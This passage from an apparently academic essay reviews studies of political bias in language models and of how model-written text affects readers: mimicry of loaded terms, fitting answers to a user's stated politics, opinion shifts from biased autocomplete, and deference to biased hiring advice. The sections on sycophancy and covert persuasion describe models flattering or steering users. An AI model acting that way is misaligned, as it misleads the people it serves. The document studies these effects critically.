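Here θ is the model's general tendency to refuse, βᵢ is the level of θ at which refusing becomes as likely as answering, and αᵢ is how sharply the statement separates models that refuse from models that don't. (The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would give negative probabilities.) The second step leaves out the refusals and places the remaining answers on a scale from left to right.

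The released GPT-3.5 avoided taking a side in 92.55 per cent of its responses, and the released Llama did so in 55.02 per cent. The liberal version of GPT-3.5 avoided taking a side in 0.42 per cent and the conservative version in 1.66 per cent. A questionnaire that forced a choice would therefore have recorded many opinions that the released GPT-3.5 did not express when it was free not to.

Wachter and colleagues also conclude that the answers themselves were fairly balanced, but this is less convincing. The released Llama scored between its liberal and conservative versions, as almost any model would if researchers pushed two copies of it in opposite directions. Although the title refers to "perceived" bias, no person judged how the answers came across, which the team left for a later study.

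Refusals can also be one-sided. Research cited in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that Google's Bard refused 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19 per cent of those asked in English.

### One model, 200,000 characters

In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) kept the forced choices but varied the character a model had to play. They took 200,000 short descriptions of invented people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach, and had seven open models complete the Political Compass Test as each person. They then repeated the test with a label added to every description, once with "right-authoritarian" and once with "left-libertarian". The three rounds produced more than 260 million answers.

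Without the labels, most characters landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, whichever model played them. The labels then moved the average position by these amounts, where negative numbers mean left or libertarian:

| Model | Label | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | left-libertarian | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | right-authoritarian | +4.67 | +7.18 |
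| Qwen2.5 7B | left-libertarian | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | right-authoritarian | +1.59 | +1.36 |

Llama's characters started on the left-libertarian side, so they had more room to move the other way. Qwen's result is odder because the left-libertarian label moved its characters to the economic right. Two other small models did the same. Perhaps the word "libertarian" moved them towards American free-market politics, where the word is usually associated with the right. This would fit Pêcheux's view that a word changes meaning between discursive formations. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares five models in Spanish, English and French. It assigns them no political identity for the similar reason that the same label may have different associations in each language.

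Descriptions without a label also affected the answers. Characters connected with history leaned left and those connected with business leaned right, mostly because of their responses to a few statements on topics such as regulating companies and selling drinking water. Bernardelle and colleagues conclude that ideology in these systems is a "context-dependent behavioral outcome". But the models were following an instruction to play a part, so the results show that they can express a range of positions, not whether they have one of their own.

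### "Illegal" and "undocumented"

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested what happens when nobody asks the model to play anyone. They put questions on ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia to ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. National election surveys supplied the baseline questions, which the team then altered in three ways:

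- They asked the same question in the terms of opposing sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants".
- They built in a premise, such as that migrants strain public services or that they help the economy grow.
- They left the question alone and described the user's politics, race, gender, age and education.

On a five-point scale, changing the terms moved the average stance 0.74 points towards the side that uses them, and changing the premise moved it 1.14 points. Every model shifted in the expected direction, a pattern the team calls "ideological mimicry".

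The terminology questions provide cleaner evidence than the multiple-choice version of the premise test, in which models judged separate statements from each side. A model that agreed with every statement in that test would have looked like a perfect mimic. Both versions of a terminology question ask about the same policy, so if a model agreed with both, its answers would not differ.

Changing the terms sometimes reversed which side a model supported, in 16.9 per cent of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2 per cent for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9 per cent of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1 per cent. Predicting text therefore does not inevitably lead to mimicry.

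The effect also varied by topic, from 0.28 points for immigration terms to 1.10 points for terms about the war in Gaza. The effect for immigration may have been smallest because developers had already dealt with the familiar dispute over the word "illegal".

Among the details about the user, only stated politics had a large effect, with answers to liberals and conservatives differing by 0.61 to 1.48 points. The user's race and gender made little difference. That result concerns the person asking, so it is not evidence of how a model writes about a Black character.

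### Changing who asks

A questionnaire may itself suggest to a model who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 American survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. This share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85 and 93 per cent when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

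Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models were already answering as if the questioner were on the left. When asked who was likely to be asking such questions, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 per cent of replies. When asked which answer that person wanted, they chose the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time.

This is suggestive, but a model that leans left for some other reason might also attribute its own answer to the person asking. The small effect of the progressive introduction is also inconclusive, because answers that already lean left have less room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel say that the default lean is real but depends on context.

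### Developers, countries and languages

If models took their positions from their developers, Chinese and American models would differ. Barmettler cites work by Buyl and colleagues which found that Chinese models were more favourable to centralised government. In Barmettler's own test, 66 models answered a questionnaire for Swiss parliamentary candidates, and their results were compared with those of 184 elected members. All the models clustered to the left of the parliament's centre, but the developer's country did not predict their positions. However, a questionnaire about matters such as a Swiss minimum wage may miss the subjects on which Chinese and American developers differ most.

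Comparisons between companies also depend on the test. In the role-play scenarios of *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left, while Grok averaged slightly right of centre, though the difference was not statistically significant. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how models aligned with partisan reporting and found that Gemini leaned right and GPT left. On Törnberg and Schimmel's version of the Political Compass, a Gemini model tied for furthest left of the six models.

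Barmettler then had eight leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referenda, using the government's summaries. Their votes were closest to the positions of centre and centre-right parties, whereas their questionnaire answers had been closest to those of left-wing parties. Grok voted yes only three times and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at almost the same rate, which looks more like caution than ideology.

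The two tests are not fully comparable, since the questionnaire offered four answers and the referenda only yes or no. GPT-5.4 also matched the national result in 47 of the 48 votes, and may have reproduced some results from its training data. Even so, the comparison casts doubt on the idea that a model's agreement with left-wing principles predicts its support for left-wing laws.

The language of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten in response to a neutral request. The team then measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two sets. This method needs no outside definition of the centre, because each model's own passages mark both ends of its scale.

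Language accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model, but systematic variation was only 12 per cent of the total. The other 88 per cent came from differences within each set of ten passages, which the team attributes to how it worded the requests. All the models received the same translations, so some of the apparent effect of language may come from the translators' choice of words.

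No language leaned the same way on every topic. *We're Cooked!* (2026) cites a study in which GPT wrote more conservatively in the languages of more conservative societies, but Amayuelas and colleagues found that the match with cultural values was no better than chance.

### Whether a stance that moves is a position

A sceptic can argue from these results that LLMs have no political position. The same model answers like a Democrat for one user and like a Republican for another, and may change sides when one noun in the prompt changes. A model with a position would keep it through at least some of these changes. On this view, any ideology in the output comes from the user.

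The argument depends on the assumption that having a position means keeping it when the prompt changes. People also give different answers when a pollster changes the wording or the interviewer, and we don't conclude from this that they have no politics. However, we have other evidence of people's politics, such as how they vote and what they will give up for a cause, while the only further evidence for an LLM is more output.

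In Pêcheux's discourse theory, a position belongs to an utterance in its circumstances and not to a lasting self. A prison director who explains the rules to inmates in the morning and lectures on freedom at a university in the evening speaks from two positions, and both are real in that they affect what his words mean. An LLM's prompt is part of its circumstances, so changing the prompt can change the model's position without showing that it had none. The theory also predicts the direction of the change, since a prompt that uses a term like "illegal immigrants" should make the model more likely to say other things that people who use the term tend to say.

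This reply preserves the idea of a position but weakens the case against the models. If the prompt helps determine the position, the user shares responsibility for it. And if every utterance has a position, finding one in an LLM's output is unsurprising. The interesting questions are which position the output takes and how much of it came from the user.

Sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users, would shift answers in the same direction as discourse theory predicts. A study could separate the two explanations by having the user reject the loaded term, but none of these studies tried this. For example, a user might write that a rival's leaflet about "illegal immigrants" is nonsense, then ask whether the people it describes should get free healthcare. If the answer moves towards the user's view, the model is accommodating the user, but if it still moves towards the leaflet's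 view, the words are having an effect of their own.

### A default that survives neutral wording

The sceptic's claim can be tested too, by treating a stance as a sum:

stance = default + pull of the wording + chance

If a researcher asks a model about the same topic in many ways, balanced between the sides, the effects of the wording roughly cancel and the average answer shows the model's default position. A model that echoes the prompt would have a default near zero, favouring neither side, while a model with a fixed position would have a default far from zero and its answers would hardly change with the wording.

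The evidence so far suggests that models have a default lean, which the wording of a prompt can easily shift. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models plain questions on 28 topics, such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?", under five word limits and with no limit. They checked the answers against a list of arguments for and against. All eight models gave more coverage and space to socially libertarian and economically left-wing arguments, and were more likely to keep them when limited to 50 words. The models showed this lean without having to choose a side on a form, so forced choices can't fully explain it. However, the economic result rests on only nine topics, and asking whether to abolish capital punishment is not quite the same as asking whether to keep it.

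Amayuelas and colleagues found something similar when they compared models' responses to requests to argue for and against a policy. An automated judge rated 14.5 per cent of the pairs as uneven. The uneven pairs were concentrated in gender, immigration and climate change, and they favoured the same side in all 11 models, which would not happen if the models were only echoing the prompt.

Some models may have no stable ideological position. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) finds a left-libertarian tendency in larger models that engage reliably with the statements, but warns against assuming that every model has a stable preference.

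Training can also create or reverse a model's default position. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) trained three models towards five positions in American politics and found that naming the ideology in the prompt then added little. Training on narrow, apparently harmless material moved a model's whole political profile in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026). A version trained on right-coded texts about music ended up in the right-authoritarian quarter of the Political Compass. This fits the idea of a discursive formation quite well, since the model had evidently learned which tastes and opinions go together.

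For Amara, the default would be what a model writes when asked for a story about a Black woman in many neutral ways. Bonil and colleagues used essentially one request in each language. If stories vary with wording as much as the political passages did, theirs are a small sample of what the models would write. Researchers should try "a story whose main character is a Black woman", "a Black woman's day at work" and a few dozen other requests before concluding that the grandmother is part of the model's default.

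### The dispute over neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires LLMs bought by US federal agencies to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

The order is still in force. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their policies (GovExec, 2025). The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance is mandatory and gave them contract templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Hickok (2026),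 in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves.

The experiments suggest two further gaps in the neutrality clause. A model that gives conservative answers to conservatives and liberal answers to liberals could comply, because the users prompted the judgments. The ban on "intentionally" encoding judgments also may not cover a default leaning that nobody chose.

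Developers have their own measures of political bias. OpenAI grades ChatGPT on five faults, according to The Decoder. One is reinforcing the user's stance, which is close to mimicry, and another is covering one side of an ambiguous topic more fully than the other. Anthropic compares a model's responses to paired requests from opposing political perspectives. The company conceded that nobody agrees on how to define or measure political bias, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

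Measurements of even-handedness can depend on which model grades the responses. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked, while Claude graders measured even-handedness differently.

Anyone writing paired requests also has to assume that an issue has two sides and choose which two, and a discourse analyst would want to examine those assumptions. ChatGPT's answer about the "rotten" Supreme Court included both critics and defenders, but it presented it as given that the defenders stood for democracy. These tests would also not detect the difference between Amara and Eliza, because neither story argues for a policy.

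### The analysts' own politics

Supporters of the order can accuse those who make the charge of ideology of being ideological themselves. The order's description of harmful diversity policies, as quoted in the Meltzer Center's *AI Meets DEI*, includes incorporating concepts such as "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Much research on LLMs and race depends on these concepts. A critic can say that analysts who begin with a theory of racial hierarchy will find that hierarchy in a story about a grandmother, and that "correcting" the story would replace the model's ideology with theirs.

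Discourse analysts can hardly deny that they have a position, since by their own theory everyone has one. The order has one too, since its phrase "ideological dogmas such as DEI" presupposes that diversity, equity and inclusion is a dogma. A developer who replies that its model favours no such dogmas has accepted that description. Tarcízio Silva's definition of algorithmic racism similarly assumes a world shaped by white supremacy, so anyone who uses it to look for racism has already accepted a claim that critics dispute.

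But pointing out researchers' politics doesn't refute their results. Claude 2.0 almost never made Juan the star student, and researchers with different politics would get the same count. Politics has more influence on which gaps researchers choose to count and what they call them. Analysts could answer much of the charge by applying the same method to groups they have less sympathy for. They might ask for matched stories about an evangelical farmer and a secular one, and have a conservative colleague help judge them. If the evangelical farmer kept learning to be more tolerant while the secular one just brought in the harvest, they should report that as the same kind of narrowing.

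## Studies of readers and users

The claim that LLMs perform discourses needs evidence about people as well as texts. Researchers have now studied people who chat with LLMs, write with them and take their advice. Discussions of this work often fail to distinguish three findings. People may recognise a pattern, as when a reader notices that Amara's strength always comes from her ancestors. They may adopt it, as when the same reader later gives her own Black heroine a wise grandmother. Or society may change, so that more people than before find this the obvious way to write about Black women.

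None of these implies another. People can recognise a stereotype and reject it, or adopt one without recognising it. Thousands of readers can also change their minds briefly without changing society.

### Recognising gender in a three-minute chat

*A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) starts from Butler's idea that gender is something people do, and tests whether people recognise gender in the way an LLM writes. In October 2026, 1,060 people from a representative sample of US adults each had five short chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. Before each chat, the researchers gave the model a number from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine) and told it to let the number shape its tone and wording. They gave it no examples, so what counted as masculine or feminine writing had to come from the model.

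Some chats were about sport, relationships or commuting, and others had no set topic. The model could not state its gender and participants could not ask about it. After each chat they rated their partner on the same scale and explained why. These are the mean ratings from the 5,264 usable conversations:

| Style the prompt asked for | Number in the prompt | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Very masculine | 0 | 1.76 |
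| Moderately masculine | 1 | 1.98 |
| Slightly masculine | 2 | 2.27 |
| Neither | 3 | 2.73 |
| Slightly feminine | 4 | 3.52 |
| Moderately feminine | 5 | 3.88 |
| Very feminine | 6 | 4.27 |

The ratings rose with every step but covered only 2.5 points of a six-point range, so participants did recognise the models' styles, but the differences they reported were small. Fadaei and colleagues suggest that participants may have found the styles moderate, disagreed with one another or hesitated to endorse a stereotype. Participants did disagree considerably, with a standard deviation of at least 1.3 points at every level. The scale probably also narrowed the range, since participants who misjudged a partner prompted at 0 could only rate it too high.

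When the prompt asked for neither gender, the mean was 2.73, about a quarter of a point to the masculine side of the midpoint. The shift is small but statistically significant, and it fits the view that people treat masculinity as the unmarked norm. However, the researchers had told the model to be neutral, so the figure doesn't describe a chatbot without such a prompt. Participants also knew that they were talking to an AI, so the shift may come from what they expect of computers rather than from the text. Telling some participants that their partner was human might have helped to separate these explanations, but the team did this only in a pilot and dropped the condition from the main study.

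Women and men gave similar ratings at the extremes. In between, women rated the models slightly more masculine than men did, though the difference was barely significant at the midpoint. This weakly supports the idea that a text's meaning depends on who reads it.

#### Participants who doubted their own cues

Models prompted to be feminine wrote longer replies with words like "aww" and "sweetie", which some participants found warm and others infantilising. Models prompted to be masculine wrote brief replies, which some found logical and others rude. The topic could affect how gender was perceived more than the style did. One participant rated a "very feminine" partner as slightly masculine because it could discuss mixed martial arts and sounded "like my husband or brother".

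Other participants questioned the cues they were using. One took football as a sign of masculinity, then added, "then again, I watched a football game yesterday too and I'm a woman". Another chose the midpoint because both men and women can enjoy basketball. A non-binary participant answered on the condition that the question was about men and women only. Fadaei and colleagues chose these remarks as illustrations and did not count how many people made similar ones.

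The experiment shows that LLMs can adopt a gendered persona when asked and that people recognise it, but not that the models do so without being asked. Because participants were asked to judge gender, we don't know how many would otherwise have thought about it. The study did not test race, or whether participants' own ideas about gender changed.

People can also recognise the same association but judge it differently, so *StereoTales* (2026) has people rate associations for both harmfulness and realism. Someone who finds Amara realistic may therefore see no harm in her.

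### Writing with an opinionated assistant

The best evidence that people adopt what a model writes comes from studies of autocomplete. In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant whose suggestions argued for one side. Waldron's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that people with this assistant were twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also more likely to say they held that opinion.

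Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published a larger follow-up of two experiments with 2,582 people in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes the results in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education while GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in favour of it. Their opinions were nearly half a point closer to the suggested position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

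The roughly 30 per cent who accepted no suggestions also shifted, which Williams-Ceci takes as a sign that seeing the suggestions may be enough to change opinions. This result is less certain than the main one, because people who reject every suggestion may have differed from the comparison group from the start. The second experiment measured opinions weeks beforehand, which addressed this problem for the group as a whole. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with an assistant again moved towards the views in its suggestions, while those without one did not.

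Most participants called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and denied that the assistant had influenced them. Pêcheux would have expected them to mistake the suggested opinions for their own, but the result can be explained without his theory. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or infer their opinions from it. Williams-Ceci says the experiments could not distinguish between such explanations.

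The result makes premise 5, that readers take up meanings without remarking on them, more plausible, but falls some way short of showing it. The researchers biased the suggestions on purpose, measured opinions only in the short term and chose topics other than race and gender. People who write an argument are also more personally involved in the text than people who ask for a bedtime story and read it aloud.

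### Following biased hiring advice

Experiments on hiring do involve race, and the effects are large. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 Americans choose candidates for interviews. Each time, participants saw five CVs and had four minutes to pick three people. Four of the CVs were about equally good, two from white men and two from Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was from someone unqualified. Participants also saw recommendations from a simulated AI with a moderate bias, which the team based on tests of three real models.

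Because participants had to pick three, anyone who avoided the unqualified man had to choose a majority from one group. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager:

| Recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring white men | Probability of choosing mostly white men |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% |
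| Only white men | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against white men | 26% | 25% |
| No white men | 0% | 9% |

The recommendations changed people's choices, but this looks more like deference to the tool than agreement with a racialised view of who belongs in which job. People followed advice that contradicted racial stereotypes about as closely as advice that matched them, and their measured associations between race and status did not predict their choices. With four similar candidates and little time, a recommendation was an easy way to break the tie. A participant who accepted both recommended men and added one of the others would count as favouring the recommended group, whatever they thought about race.

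People who distrusted the advice were less influenced by it, but not immune. When the advice excluded white men from high-status jobs, people who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6 per cent less likely to choose mostly white men than they were without advice. Participants who first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair racial groups with ideas such as high status, chose candidates who went against the stereotype up to 13 per cent more often. This is only a trend, because none of the pairwise comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

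People may defer less when they have time or have already made up their minds. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) analysed a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched the CVs themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's. The lists became fairer the more the recruiters deliberated. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they switched about a third of the time, which is a good deal of influence, but they usually kept their own answer.

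### Essays that grow more alike

Suggestions can also affect how people describe their own lives. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and wrote an email asking their boss for leave. Sixty-five of them had autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

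An Indian participant who wrote about biryani without AI suggestions described cooking it in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and serving it with date chutney. Another, who had suggestions, praised its "rich flavors and spices" and "aromatic" rice. Similarly, an essay about Diwali written without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while one written with them described "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", though it also mentioned lamps and fireworks. None of these descriptions is false or insulting, but Agarwal and colleagues object that Indians ended up describing their own food as an outsider might.

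They measured the convergence by comparing the essays' embeddings. The average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when both groups had suggestions, an effect size of 0.44 standard deviations. Indians with suggestions moved towards unaided Americans by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans with suggestions moved towards unaided Indians by 0.12. A program that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6 per cent of the time when people wrote without suggestions and 83.5 per cent when they wrote with them. For the emails, which hardly mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent, so the suggestions changed style as well as subject matter.

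These results are better evidence about the essays than about the people who wrote them. Two essays that take about half their wording from the same model will resemble each other even if neither writer's habits have changed. Indian participants took more of their text from the suggestions than Americans did, 53 per cent on average against 42 per cent, which could account for some of the larger shift in the Indian essays. The team also treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent, though they came from only 118 people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

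The participants' choice of subject barely changed. Three of 24 Indians chose Christmas without suggestions, and five of 36 did with them. The number of essays about sushi rose from zero to three. The researchers would have had to ask the participants to write again a week later, with the suggestions turned off, to find out whether they had adopted anything.

The essays could matter even if none of the writers changed, because a discourse consists partly of the texts that people come across. If more of the available descriptions of Diwali are generic, readers who know nothing else about it will get a less detailed picture.

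### The missing experiment on stories

No published experiment appears to test whether reading LLM-generated stories changes what people believe about race or gender. This is the largest gap in the evidence for the discourse claim. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to filling it, with four experiments on 782 people.

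Participants looked at photographs of strangers and picked the character traits that seemed to fit. On their own, they tended to pick traits that matched gender stereotypes. They then repeated the task with advice that supposedly came from an AI that had analysed the faces. In two of the experiments, the advice was a description of about 30 words that GPT-3.5 had written around traits the researchers supplied. One group got descriptions that matched gender stereotypes, and another got ones that contradicted them.

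Descriptions that matched the stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped than before, and contrary descriptions reversed the bias. Allan and colleagues measured the effect as a share of the bias in the advice, which was the gap between the traits it gave to men and to women. When GPT-3.5 had to use the supplied words, participants took up 51 per cent of the stereotypical bias and 45 per cent of the contrary bias, but the difference was not significant. Highlighting recommended traits without a description had worked less well when the advice went against the stereotype. Explanation in ordinary language apparently made an unexpected portrait easier to accept, which is encouraging for anyone who wants models to write more varied characters.

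But the descriptions often contained the very words that participants could choose from, so some may simply have matched them. The results were similar when the researchers let GPT-3.5 reword the traits, although it still repeated many of them. More importantly, participants were judging a particular face at that moment and believed that the AI had information about it. A reader of Amara's story, however, knows that she is invented and has no reason to treat the story as expert advice. The researchers also didn't ask participants afterwards what they thought of women in general. All the faces were white, so the experiments provide no evidence about race.

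A simple experiment could directly test whether such stories narrow what readers imagine. One group would read ten generated stories like Amara's, and another would read ten more varied ones. Some weeks later, everyone would invent a Black woman and describe her life. A third group could read human-written stories with the same plot as Amara's, to test whether it matters if a model or a person wrote the stories.

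### Whether readers can resist

A critic can object that readers supply much of a story's meaning and can also reject the meaning it offers. The British cultural theorist Stuart Hall developed this idea about television in the 1970s, distinguishing three ways of reading a broadcast. His example was a debate about limiting wages in the national interest. In a dominant reading, the viewer accepts the argument on its own terms. In a negotiated reading, the viewer agrees in general but goes on strike for better pay at their own workplace. In an oppositional reading, the viewer understands what the speakers mean but hears "class interest" each time they say "national interest".

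Amara's story can be read in all three ways. One reader may find it natural that Amara's strength comes from her grandmother. Another may like the story but remember that her own aunt, a Black accountant, never mentions her ancestors. A reader who opposes the story may see in it a demand that Black women be strong for everyone.

Hall's account supports part of the objection, because it rules out the idea that people simply absorb a story's meaning. But Hall also thought that a text favours some readings over others, and that oppositional viewers have to recognise the favoured reading in order to reject it. We can therefore infer little about which reading someone made from the fact that they recognised the favoured one. In Fadaei and colleagues' experiment, the remarks about football and basketball resemble negotiated readings, and the researchers conclude that people "may accept, reinterpret,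 or challenge" the cues. Nobody has measured how common each response is. Agarwal and colleagues' Indian participants edited at least one suggestion in 63.5 per cent of their tasks, against 59.4 per cent for Americans. This may also reflect some negotiation, though people edit text for many reasons.

#### When warnings work

Other experiments have tested what helps people to resist, with mixed results:

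- In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. It was less persuasive when the researchers had warned people that its training data favoured the opposing party's sources.
- In *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, slanted search results strongly affected opinions about ranked-choice voting, but less so among people who had come across the subject before.
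- *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that people took on less of an AI's bias if they knew that it made mistakes.
- *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found what its title states, for messages about four policies.
- Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some writers in advance that the suggestions were biased and told others straight afterwards. Neither made a difference.

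Perhaps a warning works when it gives people a reason to doubt the content, for example that the model favours the other party or often gets things wrong, rather than just telling them that a machine wrote it. This is a guess, because the tasks differed in many ways, and it doesn't easily explain why Williams-Ceci's warnings failed.

If this is right, a story like Amara's is hard to resist, because it isn't partisan and an invented detail such as her grandmother can't be factually wrong. Prior knowledge may help readers more than warnings do. People who know many Black women can easily think of counterexamples, so the stock plot should have the most influence on readers who know few. Fadaei and colleagues' sample included too few people from most minority groups for a comparison of this kind, even for gender.

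### Use outside experiments

Participants in these studies typically spent 20 to 25 minutes on a website, so claims about society are largely extrapolated from short sessions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that widespread use of the same biased model could sway a whole population. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, by the researchers who ran the hiring experiment, argues that feedback between people and biased systems can cause widespread harm. Both arguments are reasonable, since a small shift matters more when many people make it. But neither is based on measurements of a whole population, and people outside experiments also hear from friends, newspapers and other models, which may influence them in the opposite direction.

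Real use is difficult to observe because companies hold the records. In October 2024, OpenAI compared ChatGPT's replies to the same requests from users with different names. It reported that less than 1 per cent of the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. This is encouraging evidence about open prejudice towards users, but weaker evidence about discourse, because a reviewer looking for harmful stereotypes might well flag neither Amara nor Eliza.

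Bonil and colleagues did not follow any pupils, though classrooms would be a natural place to study readers. Observing a class would show whether pupils copy Amara's grandmother into their own stories, make fun of her or soon forget her.

#### The trouble with "delve"

The clearest case of a change outside the laboratory is in the use of "delve", a word that many people regard as a sign of ChatGPT. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) examines the dispute over the word. In a large collection of online news, "delve into" appeared between 1.47 and 1.69 times per million words each year from 2018 to 2022, then 4.68 times in 2023 and 4.38 in 2024. Ugwuanyi cautiously says that the timing fits the spread of chatbots. Whether journalists picked up the word or pasted it in can't be determined from these figures, so they are evidence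 about published text rather than about how people talk.

In 2024 the American investor Paul Graham claimed, in a post viewed more than 17 million times, that an email containing "delve" must have come from ChatGPT. Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such words at school, and some said that Western teachers already suspected foreign students of cheating. A *Guardian* article also attributed the models' use of the word to African workers who helped train them, on the grounds that "delve" is common in Nigerian business English. Ugwuanyi checked this against the news collection and found the highest rates in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, not in Nigeria or Ghana.

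The episode fits discourse theory better than most of the experiments do. Someone who learned English from books in Lagos reads "delve" as ordinary formal English, while Graham reads it as evidence of fraud. ChatGPT helped to create that second meaning by using the word so often, without mentioning Nigerians. But it was people who connected the word to Africa, on poor evidence, and decided whom to distrust. Ugwuanyi calls LLMs "ideological actors", which overstates the models' role here.

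The models treat varieties of English unequally. Ugwuanyi cites a 2024 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replied to ten varieties. Replies to the non-standard varieties contained 19 per cent more stereotyping and 25 per cent more demeaning content than replies to standard American English. When a linguist asked ChatGPT to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English, it exaggerated the differences and borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin, a separate language. The linguist Christian Mair sees a "standardisation paradox", in which AI may make English more uniform by favouring standard forms while also exposing users to more kinds of English than they would otherwise meet.

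The replies to Graham are a selection published by a Nigerian news site, so they can't show how often teachers mark students down for their vocabulary. They do suggest how LLMs might affect people who never use them. A student in Lagos can come under suspicion for using a word she learned at school, because chatbots have used the same word in text they wrote for other people.
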